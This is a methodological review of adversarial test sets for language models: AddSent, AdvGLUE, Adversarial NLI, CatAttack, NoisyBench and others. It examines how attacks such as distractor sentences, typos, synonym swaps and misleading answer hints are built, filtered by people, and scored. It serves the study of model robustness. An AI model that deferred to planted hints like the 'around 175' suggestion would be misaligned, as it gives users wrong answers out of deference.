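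A worker who approves one item cannot see that the distractor also came last in the previous thousand items. To find that pattern, someone has to look at the whole set, or retrain a model on it and then test the model after changing a detail that shouldn't matter.

Training on a different kind of disturbance protects models less. Some researchers add small amounts of noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, much like altering the pixels of an image. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this improved ordinary accuracy but did not defend models against AddSent. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) did find a gain of about 5 F1 points on AddSent and AddOneSent for RoBERTa-base, and a refined version added one more point. By comparison, AddSentDiverse raised its model's AddSent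 score by over 34 points. Resisting imperceptible noise and resisting a misleading sentence seem to be largely separate skills.

### Fluent distractors for reasoning models

Language models now write most new distractors, and because their English is grammatical, very few fail a fluency rule. What a test set measures therefore depends mostly on who decides that the added text is irrelevant and how they decide it.

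The best-known case is a 2025 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who added an irrelevant clause to grade-school maths problems. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), they reported drops in accuracy of up to 65% and argued that models match patterns instead of reasoning. They did not release the altered problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rebuilt the test with 945 clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Without filtering, the drop was close to the original. GPT-5.5 then judged each clause and found only 117 that were irrelevant. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no more than two points, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero.

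One rejected clause, in a problem about a shop, mentions that the goods were on sale for €12 last month. The clause is fluent, but it leaves the reader with two possible prices. The filter may also have removed some clauses that were irrelevant but tempting, which would make the test too easy. However, a more lenient judge kept 36% of the clauses, and the drop was still undetectable. GPT-4o is as old as the original paper, so its recovery must come from the better items, not from progress in models.

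Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would disrupt any maths problem. Their method, CatAttack, has GPT-4o add text to a problem until DeepSeek V3, a fairly cheap model, gets it wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and the stronger DeepSeek R1 also failed on 114 of those altered problems. Rajeev and colleagues then solved these 114 problems themselves and checked whether each had kept its original meaning. Only 60% had, although GPT-4o's instructions required it, and the model's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, so about 55 of the 114 were genuine failures.

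They took three sentences from these and attached each to 225 new problems. One was advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, another was the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third was a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" In the main result, R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single attempt, three attempts with sentences that have no effect could produce up to 4.4%. For a smaller model distilled from R1, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%.

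The results for single sentences are more informative. In the order given above, the three sentences multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, so the cat sentence had no measurable effect on R1. It raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter. But according to the abstract, it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The strongest of the three on R1, the suggestion that the answer might be around 175, is also the most relevant to the problem. In one geometry problem with the answer 61, R1 ended its reasoning by noting that the problem suggested about 175, and gave that as its answer. The suggestion passes a test of meaning because it leaves the mathematics unchanged, but R1's failure here is deference to the person asking. Newer models may still defer in this way: *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes Anthropic's reports that its recent models no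 longer use hints in the prompt. The advice about savings is clearly irrelevant to a calculus problem but less clearly so to one about a shop's monthly revenue, so nobody can approve it once for every problem.

*Breaking Focus* had a larger human check. Huang and colleagues gave five computer science undergraduates 800 pairs of original and altered questions, 200 from each of four datasets. The students judged, yes or no, whether the two versions had the same meaning and whether the answer stayed the same. The last column gives the average fall in accuracy across seven models.

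| Dataset | Same meaning | Same answer | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 94.0% | 99.0% | 29 points |
| MMLU | 93.5% | 98.5% | 38 points |
| OpenbookQA | 90.5% | 94.0% | 57 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 87.0% | 91.0% | 58 points |

Models' scores fall most on the datasets where the students found the most damage to the items, but damaged items explain only a small part of the fall. Even if models had lost a point for every altered answer on CommonsenseQA, that would account for 9 of the 58 points they lost.

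The questions put to the students may not have screened out misleading additions. One TruthfulQA question is how drinking coffee affects your growth, and the official answer is that it doesn't. The altered version begins with the claim that, according to some studies, too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so affect growth. A student could reasonably agree both that the question still means the same and that the official answer is still true. But the new text is evidence for a wrong option, which is what the model that wrote it had been instructed to produce. A model that changes its answer is relying on a misleading source. Huang and colleagues describe the additions as irrelevant context and the failure as a lack of focus, but neither description fits this example well.

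*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the checker. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds random documents, random chat histories or "hard negatives" (texts that look useful but aren't) to 11 existing datasets. The hard negatives for the retrieval datasets came with the original benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each text left the question and its answer intact, and whether it gave the answer away. The filter removed 2.7% of the items. Because the model was judging texts it had written, it could easily overlook the same ambiguities again, and it was also one of the models later tested on the benchmark.

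The abstract's "up to 80%" drop is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can drag down, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With arithmetic means, its drop is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%.

These losses are still large, and testing each type of distractor separately helps to identify them. Lee and colleagues write that random distractors are enough to undermine a model's alignment, and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias. But that fall occurred with hard negatives, which are on the same theme as the question. With random documents, which are fluent but on another subject, the score was 90.0%. They also found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as distractors became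 more similar to the question. In 2017, AddSent also relied on distractors that resembled the question.

### How newer models cope

Tests of more recent models suggest that strong reasoning models now ignore most irrelevant material. *QMFOL* (2026) added distractor rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 99.7% with no distractors to 98.8% with the most, and GPT-5.4's score at its high reasoning setting fell from 98.1% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more, falling from 85.9% to 76.6%, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 68.1% to 54.7%. Padding the problems with 600 tokens of unimportant text had little effect, so the losses came from the distractor rules rather than the extra length.

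Smaller open models vary widely in how well they handle irrelevant rules. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most were stable with up to 32 such rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b solved every problem even with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 dropped to 65% at 64 rules.

Irrelevant sentences still do more harm when they resemble the useful information. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and found that those containing numbers hurt performance much more than those without. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to as low as 93.9% on grade-school problems, and from 88.7% to 80.7% on AIME 2025, a high-school competition. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used maths problems in Bengali, the most disruptive additions gave quantities belonging to another person or thing in the same story. Reasoning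 models resisted these distractors better than other models did, but still lost 14 to 20 points.

### Are unnatural inputs a fair test?

None of these newer sets contains anything like AddAny's strings, and there are reasonable grounds for leaving them out. Encyclopedia paragraphs don't normally end with ten unconnected words, so a failure on such strings may reveal little about how a model reads ordinary text. There is also no human score for comparison, because Jia and Liang did not test people on AddAny. The search would have needed thousands of human answers. They could have shown people only the finished strings that had already caused a model to fail, but they did not. People would probably have ignored the strings, but this is a guess.

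The opposing view is that a system that understood the paragraph should have been able to give the correct answer, since it was still there and nothing contradicted it. The objection that such inputs are rare also no longer holds once someone has a reason to produce them. Jia and Liang mention spam detection as a task in which resistance to attack is a goal in its own right. A spammer will add gibberish to a message if that gets it past the filter, and no crowd worker is there to reject it.

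Which view is right depends on the claim the score is meant to support. AddSent's restriction to grammatical text is reasonable if the claim is about reading ordinary documents, and a low AddAny score should then count for less. If the claim is that a system is safe to expose to hostile users, the restriction makes the score too high because it excludes inputs an attacker could use. The size of the overestimate depends on the attacker's access. The four models of 2017 averaged 6.7 when AddAny could query them thousands of times, but 51.0 on strings built against another model. An attacker who could only reuse text built against another model would have done better with AddSent's grammatical sentences, which lowered the other models' score to 36.1.

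## How many automated attacks survive human checking, and which kinds?

AddSent only adds a sentence, but most later attacks change words in the item itself, so any edit can damage the text the official answer depends on. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts such attacks through human checking on a large scale. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, applies 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In SST-2, a model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The other three tasks are about inference. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE has only two labels, entailment or not, and in QNLI the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

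Five of the attacks work on single words. TextBugger makes typos, such as "bybble" for "bubble". TextFooler replaces important words with close matches from a table of word similarities. BERT-ATTACK uses a language model to find words that fit the context, SememePSO finds substitutes in a database of word meanings, and CompAttack combines all four methods. Three more attacks rewrite whole sentences, and the other six add distracting text or reuse items that people wrote earlier.

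### From a fooled model to a test item

Wang and colleagues aimed their attacks at three "surrogate" models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models), all trained on ordinary GLUE data. An altered item that fooled one surrogate then went through two automatic filters. It also had to fool the other two surrogates, and a word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For rewritten sentences, a program kept the versions it scored as closest in meaning to the original.

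Human checking came next. To qualify, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to label at least 17 of 20 unaltered practice items correctly (85%), with the right answer shown after each. Of the 100 workers who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI. Five qualified workers then labelled each altered item, which entered the set if at least four chose the original label. Nobody asked them whether the text read well, so, unlike in AddSent, items with typos and bad grammar stayed in if they passed the label check.

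To measure the losses, let $S$ be the items that a surrogate $f$ answers correctly before the attack. Let $A(x)$ be the altered version of $x$, let $y$ be the official label, and let $D_c$ be the items that pass every filter. Written as ratios of counts, the measures are

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : f(A(x)) \ne y\}|}{|S|}$$

$$\mathrm{Curated\ ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : f(A(x)) \ne y,\ A(x)\in D_c\}|}{|S|}$$

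$$\mathrm{Filter\ rate} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Curated\ ASR}}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

TextFooler's attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 is 95.38% and its curated ASR is 8.97%, so its filter rate is about 90.6% (1 − 8.97/95.38). Out of every 1,000 sentences that a surrogate model first labelled correctly, TextFooler changes the surrogate's label on about 954. Of these, about 606 fail to fool all three models and 105 change too many words. Another 101 do not get four matching votes from workers, and workers agree on a different label for 52, which leaves about 90 for the test set.

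### Did people reject 90% of the attacks?

The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* says that around 90% of the attacks either change the meaning or mislead human annotators too. The worked example shows a problem with this claim, since three-quarters of TextFooler's successes on SST-2 were filtered out before any person saw them. For the word-level attacks, an appendix reports each filtering stage separately. The table below gives each stage as a percentage of all successful attacks, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

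| Task | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Rejected by people | Survived | Rejected, as a share of what people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68% |
| Average | 54.6 | 25.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 63% |

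Automatic filters removed about 80% of the successful attacks. Wang and colleagues put this share at 60–80% in their analysis, but their task averages range from 77% to 85%. Human checkers rejected 63% of the attacks that reached them, or about 12% of all successful attacks.

The largest loss comes from altered sentences that fool one model but not another, which is no sign that they are invalid. When a sentence fools BERT but RoBERTa still gives the official answer, RoBERTa's answer is weak evidence that the sentence is sound. The limit on changed words is more relevant to validity, as a crude proxy for preserved meaning. The clearest evidence that an attack changed the correct label is agreement among at least four workers on a different one, which happened in only 4.6% of successful attacks. Another 7.7% were rejected because the workers were too divided.

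Nobody knows what share of all the attacks people would have rejected. The 63% can't simply be extended to the rest, because the automatic filters changed the pool. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, all three models will probably label it negative, and those correct answers count as three failures. The transfer filter therefore tends to select invalid items, while the word limit probably removes some. The "around 90%" figure fairly describes how much raw output the whole procedure discarded, but nothing in the appendix supports it as an estimate of how many attacks are invalid.

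### How strict is four votes out of five?

Some of the rejections would have happened without any attack. Wang and colleagues tested their qualified workers on 100 unaltered items per task, and the majority vote was wrong on 15 of the MNLI items and 5 of the SST-2 items. Those items would have failed the check, as would any with only three correct votes. The average worker got 80.4% of the unaltered MNLI items right, so if workers erred independently, 25% of items would get fewer than four correct votes. The attacked items were probably somewhat easier than this sample, since a surrogate model had answered them correctly before the attack. Even so, part of the 71% rejection rate on MNLI must come from ordinary disagreement.

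The rule also lets some bad items in. If an edit leaves a sentence so garbled that all five workers guess, the chance that at least four pick the original label is 6/32, or 19%, with two possible labels and under 5% with MNLI's three.

Passing by chance matters most for QNLI. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.68 on unaltered QNLI items and about 0.10 on those from the word-level attacks. The workers passed 30% of these altered items, while coin-tossing would have passed 19%. A good part of the QNLI items may therefore have passed by luck.

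At least one example printed in the paper looks invalid. One of the original questions asked whether you can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and the other asked about 24, so the label was "not equivalent". The attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, so the model was right to answer "equivalent". In another example, the attack changed people who "influenced" your life to people who "infected" it. The official label remained "equivalent", and workers may have guessed the intended word.

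The reported human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished set is weak evidence of the items' quality. For each item, Wang and colleagues picked one of the five workers at random and compared that worker's answer with the majority answer of all five. At least four workers agreed on every item in the set, so the expected accuracy is at least 80% regardless of the items' quality. The 85% on QNLI implies that the workers were unanimous on only about a quarter of the items. An independent human baseline would need answers from workers who had not voted on the items.

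### Typos survive better than synonyms

Averaged over the five tasks, workers rejected 36% of the TextBugger items they saw and 67% to 72% of those from each of the other four word-level attacks. Readers can still recognize "foolish" when it is misspelled as "fo01ish", but a substituted word may have a different meaning.

This changed the mix of failures a lot on MNLI but hardly at all on SST-2. The table starts with 1,000 items that a surrogate model initially answered correctly. The middle rows are estimates based on the published filter rates.

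| Items remaining | MNLI, typos | MNLI, synonyms | SST-2, typos | SST-2, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the model under attack | 694 | 615 | 881 | 954 |
| Also fooled the other two models | 398 | 350 | 309 | 348 |
| Changed at most 15% of the words | 137 | 67 | 112 | 242 |
| Passed by the workers | 89 | 16 | 89 | 90 |

On MNLI, TextBugger's typo attacks and TextFooler's synonym attacks start with similar success rates, 69.35% and 61.50%, but after filtering and human checking the rates are 8.94% and 1.55%. The ratio of typos to synonyms therefore rises from 1.1 to 5.8. The transfer filter barely affects this ratio, while the word limit multiplies it by 1.8 and the workers multiply it by 2.8, so the workers account for more of the shift than the automated filters do. The final MNLI test set has 402 typo items and 69 synonym items.

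On SST-2 the workers favored typos just as strongly, passing about four-fifths of them and little more than a third of the synonyms. But the word limit had already removed so many typo items that the test ended up with similar numbers of each kind, 197 and 204. The final counts therefore don't show the workers' preference.

Every item within a task has the same weight, so each attack counts in proportion to how many of its items survived. Typos make up 22% of the MNLI test and TextFooler's synonyms make up 4%. The overall score is an average over the five tasks. RTE has 304 items and MNLI has 1,864, so an RTE item has about six times the weight of an MNLI item. Neither weighting reflects how often a user would make a typo or choose an odd synonym.

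The mix of attacks affects comparisons between models. In 2021 DeBERTa beat the large version of BERT, an earlier model, by 43 points on typos (74.9% to 32.0%) and by 23 on TextFooler's synonyms (65.1% to 42.0%). ALBERT beat DeBERTa in seven of the eleven attack categories, yet DeBERTa came first overall, by 60.9 to 59.2, helped by a seven-point lead on typos. Wang and colleagues also publish the scores by category, which are more informative than the average.

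Because there are few synonym items, a model could be weak against good synonym attacks and still lose very little of its score on MNLI. The low count isn't a flaw in itself, since many of the missing items were bad.

### The third of the test that skipped the check

Of the 4,978 test items, 1,760 did not go through this curation (1,013 with added distractions and 747 human-crafted). Wang and colleagues argue that these items are valid by definition or because crowd workers had already annotated them.

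The argument that distractions preserve the label by definition is logically sound. One distraction appends "and true is true" to a sentence, which can't change what the sentence entails, and others add a random web address. But Wang and colleagues left distractions out of QQP because they might affect whether two questions mean the same thing, so they didn't consider distractions harmless in every task. In the rest of the set, an item counted as valid if five readers still gave the official answer. Items with "and true is true" appended might well fail that test, even though the addition doesn't logically change the label.

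The human-crafted items had gone through different earlier procedures. The 57 items from the adversarial SQuAD set contain distractor sentences that workers had approved for AddSent but had not labelled for QNLI. Another 193 come from ANLI, which people wrote against a live model. The remaining 497 use templates that test negation, the order of events or arithmetic. In one of these, Anne and a partner could clean a house in three hours if her speed were doubled, which is correctly labelled as entailing "less than 6 hours". Many hurried workers would probably miss this, in which case a rule requiring four votes out of five would have rejected a sound item for being hard.

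So there was a reasonable case for exempting the arithmetic items, though it differs from the one Wang and colleagues make. The exemption still makes the scores harder to interpret. DeBERTa scored between 62% and 75% on the five word-level categories, but 47% on distractions and 23% on ANLI. Some of the lowest scores come from items that were exempt from the common check, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference is due to difficulty. Having the same workers check a few hundred of these items would have helped to settle this.

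### Setting the limits from surveys

Researchers can also use human ratings to decide what an attack program may do, instead of having people vote on finished items. Morris and colleagues tried this with TextFooler and an older synonym attack, GeneticAttack. For each attack and dataset, they first collected ten ratings on each of 100 altered texts. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4, which meant "agree". In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

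*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked two judges to choose between "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar". Morris and colleagues warn against this kind of question.

A grammar checker found that 38% of the alterations introduced errors, many of a kind that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Readers asked to identify the altered film-review sentences were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

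Morris and colleagues then looked for the scores on two automatic similarity measures at which workers, on average, agreed that the text kept its meaning. They set the minimums at 0.9 for a pair of words and 0.98 for a pair of sentences. TextFooler's minimum for word pairs had been 0.5. With the new minimums and the grammar checker in place, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, a drop of 71 to 88 points depending on the dataset.

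These limits apply during the search, so the program can try another word when one is refused, whereas AdvGLUE's filters discard the item. If the search is thorough, a low success rate therefore means that few permitted edits fool BERT. The search seems to have been thorough enough, since on film reviews a search with about 4,400 queries per item instead of 27 raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

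The grammar rule contributed very little to the fall in success. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the two limits on meaning, success rose by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Removing the limit on word similarity brought success back to between 53% and 87%. For synonym attacks, then, the requirement to preserve meaning removes most of the failures, and adding a fluency requirement barely lowers success.

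Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that these limits are too strict, because workers also approved of many swaps that score below them. But they judge the attacks more harshly. When they showed workers single swaps in a short stretch of context, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid, so at 24% per swap, about 6% of two-swap attacks and 1.4% of three-swap attacks would be valid. Accounting for how many words each attack changes, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

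AdvGLUE's workers, by contrast, passed 37% of the TextFooler items they saw on SST-2. The datasets differ, and the 15% limit had already removed the most heavily edited sentences. The workers also voted on the label, not on whether the meaning had changed. Changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" shifts the meaning a little but leaves the review just as favourable, so Hauser and colleagues' rule could reject the item while a vote on the label would keep it. The vote is the better guide to validity in a sentiment test, where the label is what matters. The stricter rule is more appropriate for checking a claim that the attack changed nothing a reader would care about.

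### Scores of newer models

AdvGLUE's online leaderboard ends in July 2022 with a best score of 65.5%. A year later, *DecodingTrust* (2023) reported 78.4% for GPT-4, against 88.3% on the same items unaltered. TextBugger's typos fooled GPT-4 in 9.4% of cases and TextFooler's synonyms in 24.9%, while sentence rewrites and distractions averaged 31.6%. Typos were the easiest word-level attack for GPT-4, although BERT had found them harder than synonyms in 2021, so the workers' tolerance of typos now makes the test easier.

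In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report results for models they tested in late 2025, mostly the smaller and cheaper models in their families. They also used AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE that *DecodingTrust* introduced, which applies the five kinds of word-level attack to three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. *DecodingTrust* mentions no human vote on the labels when it describes how AdvGLUE++ was built. The first two columns of scores below are averages over the five tasks.

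| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | RTE items in AdvGLUE | RTE items in AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2 | 60.5 | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 88.9 | 45.7 |

The AdvGLUE scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 78.4%. The earlier report on the same platform, *aiXamine* (2025), describes a 576-item test, which is consistent with most of the public development set but not with the 4,978-item test set. The development items have been public with their labels since 2021, and the labelled test set since January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on either.

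AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ are both adversarial, but Deniz and colleagues treat AdvGLUE as the "clean" condition and attribute the lower AdvGLUE++ scores to adversarial changes. The two sets differ in the models attacked, the mix of attacks, and whether people checked the labels, which could explain much of the gap.

The RTE task has two labels, so guessing would score about 50%. All twenty models in the detailed results score between 42% and 58% on the AdvGLUE++ version, including those that get nine in ten right on the AdvGLUE version. GPT-4 scored between 45% and 52% in 2023, so more than two years of progress have hardly changed the scores. A weakness common to all these models could explain this pattern, but so could edits that made about half of the official labels wrong. The rejection rates in AdvGLUE make the second explanation quite plausible.

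GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE's QQP items but 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ QQP items built against Alpaca, far worse than guessing. This is a stronger hint that some attacks made the official labels wrong. If an attack replaces a word in one of two matching questions with a word of different meaning, the questions no longer match, and a model that notices will be marked wrong every time.

Researchers still use AdvGLUE++ to measure robustness. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) subtracts a model's accuracy on AdvGLUE++ from its accuracy on the original GLUE items and treats the difference as vulnerability to attack. But when an edit has made an item's label wrong, a model that reads the new text correctly is marked wrong, which increases the difference.

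## What changes when people write the attacks against a live model?

The official answer can also be wrong when a person writes a new item against a live model, because it is only what that writer had in mind. Until someone else confirms it, an apparent model failure may only be a disagreement between the model and the writer. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known set of this kind and reports how common such disagreements are.

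### The writer, the model and the verifiers

The task is inference, as in MNLI. A worker on Mechanical Turk sees a short passage and a target label, and writes a sentence (the hypothesis) that deserves that label. The instructions describe the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither. The model immediately returns a probability for each label. If it gets the label wrong, the worker explains why the model might have erred, and the task ends. Otherwise the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Workers earn a bonus only if the hypothesis fools the model and other people confirm the label.

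Two verifiers then label each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third labels it if only one of them agrees with the writer. An item can enter the development or test set if two verifiers choose the writer's label. If two verifiers agree on a different label, that label replaces the writer's and the item goes only into the training data. Nie and colleagues discard an item if no two verifiers agree. Hypotheses that the model got right also go into the training data, unverified.

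A label can be disputable even when both verifiers agree with the writer. In one passage, Greg answers a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and both verifiers called this a contradiction, while the model answered entailment. In conversation, "some" usually suggests "not all", but logically, anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it. The verifiers' votes are good evidence of how people read the sentence, but an answer based on the logical reading hardly shows that the model failed to understand it.

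Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each against a model trained on data from the earlier rounds. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Round | Model under attack | Passages | Hypotheses the model got wrong | Wrong and confirmed by verifiers | Share of apparent errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
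| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa, with more training | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

Between the first two rounds, the rate of confirmed errors fell by 56%, but the rate of unconfirmed ones fell by only 25%. A better model leaves fewer real errors to find, while writers keep producing doubtful hypotheses at roughly the old rate. Verification therefore matters more as the model improves. It also takes longer, with the average time spent per confirmed item rising from 199 seconds to 355 before falling to 284 in the third round.

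Nie and colleagues report that verifiers chose the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as in SNLI and MNLI, which workers wrote without a model. The comparison favors Adversarial NLI, because its figures match the first two verifiers' votes on items that had already passed. At least one of those two must have agreed with the writer, so the figure could not have fallen below 50%. The reported figures imply that both agreed on about seven items in ten, and the other three passed on a third vote. A hypothesis so unclear that verifiers guessed among the three labels would pass 26% of the time, compared with less than 5% under AdvGLUE's rule of four votes in five.

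### One match out of three

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a more lenient rule for a harder kind of answer. Its dataset, usually called AdversarialQA, follows the SQuAD format, in which workers write a question about a paragraph and highlight the answer. The model's answer counts as correct if its F1 overlap with the worker's answer is more than 40%, so "New York City" is accepted when the worker chose "New York". The study collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

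Three more workers answered each development and test question, and the question stayed if at least one of them gave a matching answer. A single match is better evidence here than in Adversarial NLI, because workers are much less likely to match a stretch of text by luck than one of three labels. The rule kept 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85% of those written against BERT and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that it probably discards some valid but hard questions.

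They then measured human performance by scoring one of the same three workers, chosen at random. On the test questions, people exactly matched the official answer 62.6%, 63.9% and 58.7% of the time. If passing required an exact match, every discarded question would have scored zero, and including them would lower these figures to about 55%, 55% and 49%. Some of the discarded questions were surely bad, so human performance lies between the lower and higher figures.

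*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into an open platform, and its first tasks included further rounds of both sets. It requires other people to verify items that fool the model, but it sets no single voting rule for all tasks. For hate speech, for example, trained analysts replaced crowd workers. The platform measures progress by the validated model error rate, which is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of items people wrote. Because items the model got right stay in the denominator, this rate avoids the problem described below, though it still depends on how skilled and persistent the writers are.

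The published error rates for inference appear to conflict. Kiela and colleagues report 33.2% over four rounds and 170,294 items. All but about a thousand of those items apparently come from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues report a confirmed error rate of 9.5%. Counting every unconfirmed error would raise that rate only to 18.5%. The *Dynabench* paper does not explain the difference.

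### How selection creates a gap

Suppose 1,000 items all have correct official answers, and human verifiers and a model each answer 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. The model fails 100 items, and the verifiers get 90 of those right. If these 90 become the test set, the model scores 0% and the verifiers score 100%, although they are equally good at the task. If the test set instead kept the items that the verifiers failed and the model got right, it would also have 90 items, and the scores would be reversed.

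Whether the gap remains with new annotators and new models depends on why the errors occurred. If they were random and equally likely on any item, new annotators and a newly trained copy of the model would both score 90% on the test. But if the model always fails the same 100 items, a new copy will score 0% again. The gap on those items is then real, but it covers 9% of the original pool, and people and the model still score the same on the full pool.

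Most cases lie in between. Let $p$ be the chance that a newly trained copy of the model answers a given item correctly, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across items. On the items that the first copy failed, a new copy can expect to score

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{E}[1-p]} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

For people, let $h$ be the chance that a new annotator gets the item right, with mean $\nu$ and variance $\tau^2$. Selection keeps the items that a verifier got right, so if difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for the model, a new annotator can expect

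$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[h^2]}{\mathrm{E}[h]} = \nu + \frac{\tau^2}{\nu}$$

When the average is 0.9, the variance can be anything from 0, if all items are equally likely to be answered wrong, to 0.09, if each item is always answered right or always answered wrong. A new copy of the model could then score anywhere from 0% to 90%, and new annotators from 90% to 100%. Reporting the verifiers' 100% therefore overstates human accuracy by up to 10 points, while reporting the attacked model's 0% can understate its accuracy by up to 90. Recruiting new people for the human baseline is necessary, but it corrects the smaller error.

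Bartolo and colleagues tested how much the failures depended on a single training run. They retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. By design, the original models matched none of the official answers to the questions written against them. The retrained models matched 12% for BiDAF, 19% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa. Nearly one in five of BERT's failures therefore came from randomness in the original training run, while the rest were more stable.

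A different model recovers much more. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, SNLI and MNLI, and tested both on all three rounds. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Ordinary MNLI | Round 1 (BERT attacked) | Round 2 (RoBERTa attacked) | Round 3 (RoBERTa attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa leads BERT by four points on ordinary items and by 48 on items written against BERT, but it trails BERT on items written against RoBERTa. The attacked versions of RoBERTa had extra training, so they are not quite the same as the model in the table. The result of comparing the two models on a single round therefore depends heavily on which one the writers were attacking.

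*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) used separate human votes to filter questions and to measure human performance. Workers wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions, half against a live model, UnifiedQA, and half with no model. Five other workers then answered each question. A question counted as valid if at least one of two randomly chosen answers matched the writer's. The majority vote of the other three workers determined the human score.

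| Who answered | Questions written without a model | Questions written against UnifiedQA | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | 85.7% | 3.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 72.4% | 27.1% | 45.3 |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6% | 67.4% | 14.2 |

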